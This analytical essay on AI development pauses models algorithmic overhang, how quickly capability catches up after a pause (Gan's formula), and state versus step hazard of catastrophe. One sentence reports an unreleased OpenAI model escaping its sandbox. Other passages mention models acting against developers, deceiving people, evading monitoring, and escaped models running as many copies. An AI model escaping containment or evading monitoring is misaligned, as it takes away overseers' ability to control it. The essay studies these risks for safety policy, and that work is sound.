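According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's default explanation, which bears directly on pauses, is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had stored up and then used accumulated compute for several larger runs in quick succession. This is consistent with the scores in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026),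 where GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

If gw is right, OpenAI went through something like an accidental pause in pretraining, and the critics' mechanism worked much as they describe, because the company could accumulate algorithmic progress for two years and then use it within months. But the case only partly resembles a real pause, since OpenAI kept improving its models by other means throughout and could learn from rivals that had not stopped.

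The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Broader indexes of capability show no similar break. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. A sudden improvement in prediction may therefore correspond to a steadier improvement in what models can do.

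### Progress without better pretraining

Pretraining loss also misses much of algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also relays Anthropic's concern that companies under a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train.

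Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining by comparing 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the frontier companies' closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially once developers can no longer improve their models through pretraining.

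Improvements of this kind make existing models more capable immediately, even during a pause on pretraining, which reduces both the overhang and the time gained by pausing. If the rules also banned the use of better post-training but allowed research on it, developers would build up a larger store of unused methods.

### What existing models could still discover

Companies could also keep using their existing models for research during a pause. As a sign of how much this already helps, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, completed very demanding pieces of work on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, and that a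 shortage of compute for experiments has not cancelled the gain. Davidson adds that such a shortage could still appear, and that progress might slow a great deal if training runs could not grow.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) questions whether AI labour caused the speed-up. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up came with its first reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic may have made the same change later. If so, existing models would add less to research during a pause than Davidson expects.

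Existing models are probably best suited to work that can be tested clearly with little compute. They can rewrite code to do the same calculation faster, and a program can check that the output is unchanged. They can also test different selections of training text. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. Some of these gains may shrink in large models, which have room for more mediocre text. Existing models could also propose new network designs, but nobody could confirm how those designs behave in training runs larger than the rules allow.

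The effect on later progress depends on whether companies are allowed to turn these discoveries into better models. Many economic models of AI research use a ratio, r, which Davidson estimates by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work, and progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. A rule that limits only the size of training runs would not interrupt this loop, because a company could train a better model with the same compute and use it for research. A ban on more capable models would interrupt it. Companies could run more copies of their existing models as chips accumulated, but the copies would not get better at research.

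In its post, OpenAI calls it conceivable that many fundamental advances in pretraining will come in quick succession as soon as 2027. A pause through 2027 would delay these advances if producing them requires stronger models than today's, but if today's models are enough, the advances would accumulate during the pause and be available for the first training run afterwards.

### When a dangerous system fits under the cap

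Over a long pause, better methods also weaken a fixed compute cap. Suppose a dangerous system would now need 100 times as much compute as the law allows. As methods improve, the compute it needs falls toward the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the rate | Time until the system fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Fixed data and model size (Gundlach) | 9.8 years |
| 3× | Long-run estimate for pretraining (Epoch AI) | 4.2 years |
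| 16× | Low catch-up estimate (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 1.7 years |
| 60× | High catch-up estimate (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 1.1 years |

The catch-up estimates are probably much too high for a pause, since no developer would have built the dangerous system yet. They become more relevant if somebody builds it in secret or if others learn what is possible from a stolen model.

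Training costs fall faster than compute requirements because chips also get cheaper. If efficiency triples each year and chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent, the cost of training a given system falls about 4.5-fold a year. A run that costs $10 billion today would cost less than $30 million after about four years, or after nearly seven if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year. At that price, a developer can rent the chips almost immediately. Barnett worries that governments may then be unable to monitor all the relevant compute. Thousands of organisations could pay for a $30 million run, whereas only a few companies can afford a $10 billion cluster, which is built in plain view.

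Small developers may gain less from new methods than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10^16 operations, efficiency has improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, which is less than hardware has improved. But a $30 million run is far larger, so it would benefit from many of the methods that only work at scale.

Methods would also improve without a pause, and small groups would eventually be able to train the same system. But the largest companies would probably have had it for years by then, and governments and researchers would have had some time to study it and prepare defences, provided that it had not already caused a catastrophe. After a long pause, the first developer to build it could be one that nobody is watching. A one-year pause carries little of this risk, because most dangerous runs would still be large and visible after a threefold fall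 in the computing requirement. Over five years at the same rate, the requirement would fall 243-fold. Unless the rules also restrict research, regulators would have to lower the cap by about that much to keep the same system out of reach, and then inspect every data centre that could still exceed it.

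## How quickly capability catches up after a pause

Developers would come out of a pause with more chips and better methods, but without having built any stronger AI systems. Two simple models describe what might happen next. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause makes every later system a year late. In the second, developers jump to the level they would have reached without the pause as soon as it ends. In *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that the actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two, but he doesn't claim to know where.

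Suppose an AI system would arrive in month 18 if nobody paused, and all developers stop for the first 12 months. If progress then resumes from where it stopped at its old rate, the system arrives in month 30. If developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without the pause, it still arrives in month 18, and everything they would have built in the first year appears at once when the pause ends. People who count a year's pause as a year gained assume the first scenario, while people who warn about overhang usually assume something close to the second.

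OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If methods improve threefold a year, it would have performed like a model trained in 2022 with about 1/81 of GPT-4's compute, so more chips alone would not have let developers match GPT-4 in 2018. After a pause, developers would have newer methods as well as more chips, so they could catch up further than this example suggests. But they would not have practiced using those methods at a larger scale. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier.

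### Progress that never happens during a pause

Full catch-up is also unlikely because AI progress speeds up later AI progress. Better models help researchers write code and can generate training data. They also bring in revenue and investment that pay for larger training runs, and they make it easier to hire. During a pause, these effects grow more slowly or stop growing, so some of the progress that would have happened is lost rather than stored up for later release. Stein-Perlman notes that frightening new capabilities might instead lead governments or companies to hold development back, but he thinks the effects that favour progress are stronger overall.

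The size of this loss depends on how much research now benefits from better models. METR has estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent. Tadepalli counts the effect of extra compute for experiments separately, although a company has good reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive.

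During a pause, a company could keep adding compute for experiments if the rules allowed it, but its AI assistants would stop improving. If METR's estimate is right, most of what has recently been speeding up research would stop growing. On Tadepalli's estimate, more than half of it could keep growing, although the company would have less reason to add compute once its researchers' productivity levelled off. Either way, the company would keep the research speed it already had, because it would keep its existing models.

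A pause that also slowed the growth of compute would leave even less to catch up with. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute leads to better algorithms as well as larger training runs. They apply this to METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

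This result applies less to a rule that limits only training runs, because companies' total compute would keep growing. The model also excludes the possibility that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement on a fixed number of chips.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan's model gives a numerical estimate of catch-up during the takeoff period, the climb from fully automated coding to AI that beats top human experts. Gan measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the beginning of this period to 1 at the end. It grows according to the following law:

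dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's compute, x is the share it gives to capability research, and t is time in months. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to research compute. With ε = 1/2, four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The function φ(F) represents how much AI of capability F helps researchers. It rises tenfold between the beginning and the end, so AI progress speeds up later progress in the model.

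Compute grows as K = K_0 × e^(Gt), where K_0 is the initial amount and G is the monthly growth rate. If compute doubles every six months, G is ln 2/6. With ε = 1/2, growth in compute alone makes research speed grow at a rate of γ = εG = ln 2/12 per month, so it doubles every year. Better AI also speeds up research, so by the end of an 18-month takeoff, research is 28 times as fast as at the beginning. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to reach the end.

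| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, close to the long-run trend in training compute |
| Response of research speed to compute (ε) | 1/2 | Illustrative |
| Gain in research speed from better AI | Tenfold by the end | Illustrative |
| Share of compute for capability research | 50 percent | Illustrative |

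Gan describes the magnitudes in the scenario as "judgments, not estimates". The 18 months come from a worked example in proposals that the AI Futures Project calls tentative. That group's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians ranging from 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The value of ε, however, is close to what others assume. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, quadrupling compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast, compared with twice as fast in Gan's scenario.

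### The formula for resumption

Suppose a company develops at full speed until month z, stops capability research for δ months, and then resumes with the same share of its compute as before. Let t_0 be the month in which it would have reached some later milestone without the pause, and t_p the month in which it reaches the milestone with the pause. Rearranging the capability law gives

dF/φ(F) = (xK_0)^ε × e^(γt) dt

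The left side depends only on capability. The company therefore needs the same amount of research to get from the level at which it paused to the milestone, whether it pauses or not. Integrating the right side shows that the research done between two dates is proportional to the difference in e^(γt) between them. Without the pause, the company does the work between months z and t_0, which gives e^(γ·t_0) − e^(γz). With the pause, it does the work between months z + δ and t_p, which gives e^(γ·t_p) − e^(γ(z+δ)). Setting the two equal gives Gan's formula:

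e^(γ·t_p) = e^(γ·t_0) + e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1)

The last term is the research the company missed during the pause. The company still has to do this research, but it can now do it faster because it has more compute. The function φ no longer appears in the formula, so the formula holds however much AI speeds up research. That speedup affects only t_0, the date without a pause.

For a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period, z = 0 and δ = 12. Since γ is ln 2/12, e^(γδ) is 2, and for the final milestone e^(γ·18) is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. The formula then gives e^(γ·t_p) = 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so t_p = 12 × ln 3.83/ln 2, or about month 23.2. The pause therefore delays the final milestone by only about 5 months, because the takeoff that follows it takes about 11 months, compared with 18 without a pause.

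| Date of milestone without the pause | Date with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Just after month 0 | Just after month 12 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |

The company catches up fastest at first. It resumes with four times the compute it had when it stopped, so it advances twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without a pause. By the last milestone it is only about 1.35 times as fast, because its compute has had just five months' more growth than it would have had at that milestone without a pause. The upper half of the capability range, which contains most of the danger in Gan's scenario, takes 2.1 months after the pause, compared with 2.9 months without one.

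Both simple models are extreme cases of this formula. If research speed did not grow (γ = 0), every later milestone would be 12 months late, as in the model where progress resumes at its old rate. If it grew extremely fast, the company would reach all the milestones it had missed almost as soon as the pause ended, and later ones on time. If growth in compute doubles research speed every year, the delay falls between these extremes.

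The example also shows how much the feedback from better AI matters. By month 12, a company that had not paused would be doing research about four times as fast as at the beginning. Compute would contribute a factor of two, and better AI nearly another two. The company that paused would resume with only the gain from compute.

### How the result changes with other inputs

Putting other values into the formula changes the result considerably. In every row below, compute doubles every six months unless the row gives another rate.

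| Case | End without pause | End with pause | Delay at the end | Time from resumption to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month pause at the start | Month 18 | Month 20.4 | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24-month pause at the start | Month 18 | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36-month pause at the start | Month 18 | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |
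| 12-month pause from month 12 | Month 18 | Month 27.3 | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 12-month pause at the start, compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Month 18 | Month 24.7 | 6.7 months | 12.7 months |
| 12-month pause at the start of a 9-month takeoff | Month 9 | Month 17.1 | 8.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 12-month pause at the start of a 36-month takeoff | Month 36 | Month 38.0 | 2.0 months | 26.0 months |

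A company regains more of the lost time when more of the takeoff remains after the pause. A one-year pause delays the end of a 36-month takeoff by only two months, but delays the end of a 9-month takeoff by eight. A company also regains less time if it pauses late, because it has little time left to use its extra compute.

The three-year pause comes closest to the sudden jump that critics fear, because the whole takeoff then takes less than four months. But this assumes 64-fold growth in compute, which is implausible for the world's stock. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the takeoff would take 5.8 months. That is still a third of its usual length, so a long pause could lead to a very fast takeoff even with slower growth in hardware. The takeoff would still end almost two years later than it would without the pause.

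Gan's model may understate catch-up because it assumes that capability research stops completely during the pause, so compute builds up but unused methods do not. Under a perplexity limit, research on methods could continue, so Larsen and colleagues expect capability to catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the original trend, if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it. They also point out that almost every kind of slowdown builds up something that can speed later catch-up. For instance, a company that has to move compute out of capability research can move it back when the rule ends.

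Other assumptions may make the modelled catch-up too fast. In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, and the company can use all of it for research as soon as the pause ends. The company also goes back to using half its compute for capability research, although after a one-year pause an eighth would be enough to follow the original path exactly one year late. Competition would probably push companies to use more than an eighth, but having the extra chips would not by itself make them catch up.

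### Anthropic's six-week delay

The pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a recent example of a partial pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to other projects, including alignment. Customers kept access to its current models. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

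Yet the median delay to dangerous capabilities in Lifland's modelling is only two to three days, because Anthropic did not stop its research and development. It could still improve its methods, run experiments and use its existing models to help with both. The pretraining run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers have found by then.

Most of the difference between six weeks and three days therefore comes from progress that continued during the pause, so the case is a poor test of how quickly a company catches up after a full halt. Gan's formula gives a delay of about 15 days for a six-week halt to all capability research at the start of the takeoff period, at least five times the estimate for Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in many ways, but it shows that the delay depends heavily on what the pause stops.

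Other results from the AI Futures Project's work fit this explanation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest takeoff model and finds that restrictions on the newest AI model have a limited effect because researchers keep working with a slightly older one. A broad restriction on research has a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

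The estimate of two to three days was also made while the delay was still under way, and nobody can observe when Anthropic would have reached the same capabilities without the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that employees would probably expose a sham pause. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to other work, which suggests that the decision involved a real sacrifice but gives little indication of how fast the company will catch up.

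Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Like Anthropic's slowdown, this is only a partial case of a pause, because competitors continued and OpenAI could still learn from them.

### Practical limits on a sudden jump

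Large pretraining runs take months, and post-training and testing add more time, so the first model from a larger run would appear some months after the pause ended. If a company made no progress in its first three months back while waiting for such a run, the effect in Gan's example would be the same as a 15-month pause. The takeoff period would end in month 24.9, less than two months later than in the original example. Capability would not jump overnight, but it could still catch up quickly over the following year.

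Developers might not have to wait for a new pretraining run. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If so, a company could start improving its existing models on the day the pause ended, and the improved models could help prepare the next large run.

Larger runs also bring new engineering problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in training compute to slow because of its cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of managing traffic between very large numbers of processors. Training compute has since continued to grow about fivefold a year, so developers have found ways around many of these obstacles. But they did so while increasing the size of their runs in stages, and after a long pause they might meet several of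 the problems at once. Even a leading company can get stuck, as OpenAI reportedly did when it failed for two years to scale up its pretraining.

Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for a training run much larger than any before it. Developers might turn money into compute, and compute into capability, about as efficiently as before, or the extra spending might gain them almost nothing. He again expects something in between. If returns fall sharply beyond familiar scales, developers have good reason to scale up in steps, and each step takes time.

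This is unlikely to matter much for a one-year pause. A training run 2 to 2.5 times as large as before would be a smaller increase than developers have been making every year, and they would have had the whole pause to prepare for it.

After a three-year pause, a developer could have 16 times as much compute as before. It could scale up its training runs in one leap or in three steps of about 2.5-fold each. If each step took six months, including tests and repairs, the developer would reach full scale in 18 months. The same increase would take about 21 months at the usual growth of fivefold a year, so training compute would grow only slightly faster than normal. With three-month steps, the increase would take nine months. Competition would push developers towards shorter steps or a single leap, especially if several resumed on the same day with similar amounts of compute. A company that feared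 losing a very expensive run would have a reason to go more slowly, but it might not do so if it expected a rival to take the risk.

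## Whether faster catch-up raises the risk of catastrophe

Developers who catch up quickly after a pause spend less time with AI systems of each strength. Critics consider this dangerous because people would have less time to test each system before the next arrived. But faster developers would also expose the world to a dangerous range of capability for less time, perhaps one month instead of three. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the danger comes from having a system and how much comes from building the next one.

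### State hazard and step hazard

Gan works with two kinds of hazard, a distinction that goes back to Bostrom. State hazard is the risk of catastrophe per month from having a system of a given capability in use. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer they run it. Step hazard is the risk of catastrophe from advancing to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. If capability grows at speed v, the hazard per month at capability F is

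h(F) + k(F) × v

where h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge scales both down in the same proportion. Cumulative hazard is the total of both kinds over a period.

Suppose state hazard is 1 percent a month throughout some range of capability. A company that takes six months to cross the range accumulates 0.06 of state hazard, and one that takes three months accumulates 0.03. The faster company has twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, so both accumulate the same total step hazard.

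In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this kind of accounting to technology as a whole. In their basic model, the hazard at any moment depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress lowers the total risk because the world spends less time at each level. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

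They then consider a second model, in which risk comes from developing new technologies. The effect of speed in this model is ambiguous. Speed makes no difference if each experiment carries the same risk regardless of how many others are under way, as in Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times somebody pulls the trigger. A permanent halt is the safest course because the world never runs the later experiments, whereas a delay-only pause postpones them.

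In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the revision, gives an important exception. If hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes developing new technologies riskier in total. The commentary still treats the paper as a case against technological pauses in general, on the ground that risk can only be "outrun".

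That reading goes too far, because the main result in Trammell and Aschenbrenner concerns speeding up or slowing down all technologies together, and they give an example where it fails. Suppose advancing technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k over time t, while separate policies and tools scale it down by a factor of (1 + t)^2, however fast technology moves. The hazard added up over all future time is finite when k is below 1, so civilization may survive, but it is infinite when k is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain. A pause on frontier AI resembles this example more than a general slowdown, because it holds back one technology while most other work continues.

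### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan finds that catch-up can make a pause lower the risk of catastrophe even if safety research has no effect. This is the hardest case for a pause, because the company is no better at controlling AI when it resumes.

Suppose the company pauses for δ months, starting in month z, when its capability is F_z. It keeps its current model, so the pause adds δ × h(F_z) of state hazard. Step hazard is zero during the pause. Afterwards the company still has to take the same steps it would have taken without the pause, so if step hazard is proportional to speed, total step hazard doesn't change.

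The saving comes from the time after the pause. According to the formula for resumption, e^(γ·t_p) = e^(γ·t_0) + C, where t_0 and t_p are the dates of a milestone without and with the pause, and C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1) is the research missed. Differentiating both sides with respect to capability gives the time the company spends per unit of capability, written t′:

t_p′ = t_0′ × e^(γ·t_0) / (e^(γ·t_0) + C)

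The fraction is below one, so the company spends less time at every later level than it would have without the pause. The share of time it saves is C/(e^(γ·t_0) + C). Weighting the saved time by the state hazard at each level, and adding it up from F_z to the end of the takeoff period at F = 1, gives the change in cumulative hazard:

ΔH = δ × h(F_z) − ∫ h(F) × t_0′(F) × C/(e^(γ·t_0(F)) + C) dF

This is the exposure while waiting minus the exposure saved by crossing later levels faster.

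For a 12-month pause at the very start, C is 1. The first model's state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard. The later reduction is much larger because the later models are far more dangerous. Without the pause, the company would have reached the upper half of the capability range between months 15 and 18, and for those dates the formula gives a 26 to 30 percent reduction in time. State hazard makes up half of the 1.386 total in Gan's scenario, or 0.693, and the pause cuts this by about 29 percent, or 0.201. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by a net 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 70.3 percent.

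The benefit depends on when the pause begins:

| Start of a 12-month pause | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | −4.7 points |
| Month 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | −4.9 points |
| Month 12.8 | 0.268 | 0.268 | None |
| Month 15 | 0.616 | 0.246 | +7.7 points |

The risk that a pause removes changes little from row to row, but the risk that waiting adds rises more than twentyfold, because a company that pauses late already has a dangerous model in use. Any 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the overall risk. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, a pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 2.3 percentage points, but companies can begin one as late as month 30 without raising that probability.

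Many people would start from a lower probability than 75 percent. Gan cites one forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If every hazard is lowered in the same proportion, the pause at the start still reduces the risk, but by less. If the probability without a pause were 25 percent, the pause would reduce it to about 22 percent.

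### Assumptions that reverse the result

If all models are equally dangerous, the pause at the start raises the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it. The extra exposure is the monthly state hazard times the delay to the end of the takeoff period, which is 5.2 months for this pause. Spreading the scenario's 0.693 of state hazard evenly over 18 months gives 0.0385 a month, so the pause would add 0.20 and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to almost 80 percent. Equal danger seems unlikely, since both sides of the debate expect stronger systems to be much more dangerous, but the early pause helps only because hazard rises steeply with capability.

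This benefit also depends on compute continuing to grow during the pause. If the company's compute stood still, it would repeat its old path a year late without catching up. When safety research yields nothing, the catch-up that critics fear is the only way a pause can reduce the risk. Without it, the pause would add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and subtract nothing, raising the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 percent.

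For the same reason, a steady slowdown does worse than an early pause in this setting. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, so that the takeoff period ends in month 30. The company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that forces researchers to work with models 21 months old raises the probability by 16.8 percentage points, because it adds most of its delay near the end.

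Gan's state hazard depends only on how capable the models are, not on how many copies are running. One commenter on the AI Impacts essay thinks the number of copies is much of what people mean by overhang. The commenter estimates that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight, so an escaped model could run in a great many places. After a pause, the company reaches every capability level with more chips than it would otherwise have had, so it can run more copies of each model.

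The result could change a great deal if state hazard at each level is proportional to the company's compute. With the probability of catastrophe still 75 percent without a pause, waiting for 12 months at the start would add 0.061 to state hazard instead of 0.028. The company would still cross later levels faster, but the extra copies would more than cancel the benefit, and state hazard after the pause would rise by about 0.29 instead of falling by 0.20. The probability of catastrophe would reach 82 percent. Strict proportionality may be too pessimistic, since many copies of one model share the same flaws and a company may discover those flaws from a few copies. If state hazard is proportional to the square root of compute, the two effects would cancel after resumption, and the pause would add only the hazard from the wait itself.

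### Step hazard that grows faster than speed

In all these calculations, crossing a range of capability twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month and halves the number of months. More generally, suppose step hazard per month is k × v^p, where the exponent p describes how it responds to speed. Crossing a distance D takes D/v months, so the total is

k × v^p × D/v = k × v^(p−1) × D

Doubling the speed leaves the total risk unchanged if p = 1, raises it by 41 percent if p = 1.5, and doubles it if p = 2. If p is below 1, moving faster lowers the total risk.

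Gan assumes p = 1 and acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if the true relation were steeper. The scenario's inputs are enough to estimate how much risk it would add. The following table holds the probability without a pause at 75 percent and gives the probability with a pause. It again assumes that safety research has no effect and that state hazard doesn't depend on the number of copies.

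| Exponent p | After a one-year pause at the start | After a three-year pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |

A one-year pause becomes harmful when p exceeds about 1.6, and a three-year pause when it exceeds about 1.35. A longer pause makes the catch-up faster, so it does more good if speed is harmless and much more damage if it isn't. The three-year column assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the three-year results would be about 65 percent at p = 1 and 89 percent at p = 2. Slower hardware growth therefore narrows the range but doesn't remove the disagreement.

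There are good reasons to think p is above 1. Suppose evaluators need two months to find a dangerous flaw in a new model. A company that builds a new generation every four months can fix the flaw before it starts the next one. A company that builds a new generation every month will have built two more by then, probably with the same flaw. Governments also need time to investigate an incident and change the rules, and they can't work twice as fast just because AI companies do.

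Some safety work has the opposite tendency. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the danger from every biological experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be in every laboratory. In AI, software that monitors agents for suspicious behaviour may resemble the wastewater monitoring, while careful human testing resembles the equipment. If most protection came from automated monitoring, p could be close to 1 or even below it. Nobody has measured p for AI, and most of the evidence about how models misbehave comes from companies that study each new model for some time before the next.

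### The argument from feedback loops

In the 2023 debate, critics of a pause argued that speed is dangerous because it can leave researchers unable to correct their mistakes. People rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves and fix what is wrong. This only works if they can still intervene when they notice a problem. As long as each AI system is only modestly more capable than the last, researchers can use well-tested systems to help align new ones. After a sudden jump, the new system may be much more capable than both the researchers and every system they trust. Some critics thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps.

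The same critics expected a pause to weaken the feedback loop even before the jump, since researchers could only test their ideas on existing models. They pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. Much of the theory from that period was of little use for later systems, and the critics feared that a pause would bring back such speculation.

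The historical comparison is weaker now than it was in 2023. Researchers who had to stop at today's models could still study agents that deceive people, evade monitoring and attack computer systems, which nobody could do before 2020. Some of what they learned would probably apply to stronger systems, although nobody knows how much. The worry about a jump has weakened less. It is a clear reason to think p is above 1, but it doesn't establish how far above, which depends on how sudden the jump would be.

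In Gan's example, a one-year pause takes less than a month off the time the company spends in the upper half of the capability range, where feedback would be poor anyway. If compute kept doubling every six months, a three-year pause would leave the company less than a month in the upper half, which is much closer to what the critics describe.

Defenders of a pause reply that the total time before dangerous systems arrive matters more than how fast progress is at the end. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. On this view, a later arrival gives people more years to develop safety research, regulation and defences, even if the final progress is fast. The example in which safety measures improve with time regardless of what happens to technology supports this reply.

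In an essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is to spread two years of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. Both cases take the same total time, so the reply about total time doesn't help if catch-up is complete. Stein-Perlman leaves the question open but thinks time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous AI looks like, and when governments may be more willing to act. Smoother progress would also give officials and auditors more practice with models of intermediate strength.

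When catch-up is incomplete, a pause gives researchers more time with weaker models and less with stronger ones. In Gan's one-year example, the company spends about six months longer below the midpoint of the capability range, counting the pause itself, and a little over three weeks less above it. If all time below the midpoint is equally useful, the pause is a net loss only when a month with the stronger models is worth more than about seven months with the weaker ones. A ratio that high is conceivable, since Amodei's comparison of early alignment work to studying psychology in bacteria implies that the value of research time can rise very steeply as models improve. But such a steep rise is less likely over the next stretch of AI progress than over the last one, because researchers already have models they can learn from.

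### What a month of partial learning is worth

A real pause would probably teach researchers something. Gan's condition for whether a month of pause lowers the risk compares three quantities:

- m is the monthly growth of safety knowledge. A month of research reduces every later hazard by a factor of e^(−m), or by roughly m when m is small.
- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning all the hazard that remains until the end of the takeoff period.
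- w is the hazard of standing still, which is the monthly state hazard of the current model after allowing for the safety knowledge the company already has.

An extra month of learning saves about m × A of later hazard and adds w of exposure, so its value is

m × A − w

If the company cares only about the risk of catastrophe, it should wait for as long as this is positive. The condition assumes that after waiting, the company follows exactly the path it would have followed otherwise, with no catch-up, so it separates the benefit of learning from the effect of speed.

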